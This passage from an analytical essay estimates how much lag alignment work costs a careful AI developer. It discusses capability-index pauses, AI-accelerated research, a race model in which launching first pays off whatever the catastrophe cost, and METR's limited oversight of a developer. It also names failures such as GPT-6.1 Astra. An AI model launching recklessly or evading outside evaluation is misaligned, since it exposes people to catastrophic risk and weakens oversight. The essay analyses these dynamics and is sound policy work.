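OpenAI's August pauses caused no visible setback on the ECI, where Astra took first place after its release in early September. But the index couldn't have detected a loss of two weeks of progress, which is worth only about half a point. When Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158 in May, the margin of error ran from 155 to 166.

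The companies' finances also suggest they could absorb a short delay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported in late August that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. But most of that growth came before the August pauses, so it doesn't show that the pauses cost the companies nothing.

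Longer delays seem to have hurt developers more. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause hurt OpenAI competitively. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index late that month, according to the firm's page on the model, but Anthropic had released it on September 22, too early for the pause to explain that lead. In the clearest case, Amodei said that Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding Mythos back. These reports roughly fit a leader being about seven weeks ahead, but both come from companies that were asking for rules that would also slow their rivals.

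### When AI speeds up the research

The formula assumes g stays the same for both developers. This assumption could be badly wrong if AI does much of the research, because a developer with better AI would then improve it faster.

Suppose the leading developer takes 12 months to make as much progress as a year brings at today's speed, then 6 months to make the same amount again, then 3. Suppose also that a careful developer follows the same path 6 months later.

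| Month | Leader's progress | Careful developer's progress | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 year's worth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The careful developer stays six months behind, but the gap in ability triples. If the developer also limits how much of the research its AI may do, as Anthropic does for 14 days after training a new leading model, the lag in months could grow too.

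General acceleration shortens the delay from compute overheads. If all progress became twice as fast, g would rise from 15 to 225, and needing twice the compute would delay a developer by less than seven weeks instead of three months. Alignment work that needs calendar time would become more of a burden, because a two-week review would still take two weeks and the developer would give up twice as much progress.

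Researchers don't know whether such a runaway will happen. Ho explains that in the usual model it depends on whether returns to software research are greater than 1, and estimates fall both above and below 1. If new algorithms bring gains only with ever larger training runs, a shortage of chips could hold the leader back. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that progress could also be limited by how well millions of automated researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results.

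There is little direct evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving some abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the estimate covers only one company. According to Globaia's summary, METR's assessment was subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety before METR could reach a conclusion.

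### Other limits of the conversion

The compute for running a model needs a separate calculation because a developer uses it for every customer. If alignment doubled that compute and the developer's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the developer would need about nine months of growth to serve as many customers as before. More efficient ways of running models would shorten that.

A short lag may also hurt a developer as much as a long one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which whoever comes second gets almost nothing, so a developer that is 13 days late would lose as much as one that is two years late. Tan also argues that fear of a catastrophe won't slow such a race, because both sides would suffer it whichever one launched first. If the prize is worth 100 and the first system to launch has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that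 costs each side D, launching first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2D, and waiting while the rival launches is worth −0.2D. Launching first is therefore better by 80, however large D is.

This result depends on both systems being equally dangerous, but alignment work is meant to make the careful developer's system safer. If that system had only a 5% chance of causing the disaster, its careless rival would gain 80 − 0.15D by launching first. A rival that understood this would prefer to wait if D were larger than about 533. Tan's result fits better when the rival doesn't believe the careful system is any safer.

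Small gaps between competitors could also make everyone less careful. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien summarises a model, built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety tends to be highest when one competitor has an overwhelming advantage, and it can be especially low when the leader is only slightly ahead, because the others may cut safety to catch up. A seven-week lead looks like a slight one. If so, a careful leader that used part of its lead for alignment might make its rivals less careful.

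### Whether a careful developer keeps pace under each view

If the benefits of alignment offset the resources it takes, as Berg and colleagues hope, the careful developer keeps pace and may even lead. A technique that cut the compute needed for a given ability by 10% would put it about two weeks ahead, but only if rivals couldn't get the same saving without the alignment. Rivals can get RLHF's saving that way, so RLHF would leave the two roughly level. The larger gain might come from avoiding failures like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose replacement took nearly two months.

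If aligned AI can nearly match unaligned AI, the time a careful developer loses depends on how close the match is. Supporters of amplification aimed for a 10% overhead, which would mean a 13-day delay, and most leaders could lose that much time and stay ahead. Christiano guessed that alignment would take 5–50% of investment, which would mean a delay of one week to three months if the money would otherwise have bought compute. A three-month delay would usually lose the careful developer first place. With the eight-month lag from weak-to-strong training, open models would probably overtake the developer too. That lag shrinks if the rival also has to train on flawed human judgements, so Christiano's view looks most plausible where cutting corners doesn't get much more out of the model.

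If alignment adds as much time as Yudkowsky expects, a careful developer usually couldn't keep pace on its own. He expects a delay of at least six to twelve months on a project that would take a careless rival one to two years, and no single model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of the ECI for six months. OpenAI's combined run at the top with o1-mini and o1 was barely long enough to cover a six-month delay. The careful developer could keep pace if rules slowed every developer by about as much.

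If safe designs are less efficient, the careful developer might keep pace on some work but not the rest. Refusing to use looped transformers would set it back about five weeks, given the roughly 30% speed gain estimated for one recipe. Safeguards that multiply the compute for 0.1% of actions by a hundred would set it back 13 days. But the formula can't estimate a lag for an ability that the safe design lacks entirely, because no amount of compute would supply it. An adviser that can't act would never match an agent at running a customer's accounts. If the missing ability were AI research, the careful developer would fall further behind every year.

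If alignment is unsolved, k has no finite value and a careful developer has to stop. Each month that its rivals continue then adds a month to its lag. On Yudkowsky's account, the rivals aren't getting closer to a product that anyone could safely use, so the important question is whether they stop too. A discovery could change the answer abruptly. Some of the researchers Hebbar describes expect a method with an alignment tax below 0.001%, which the formula converts to about two minutes. The careful developer's lag would then be almost entirely the time it had spent waiting for someone to find that method.
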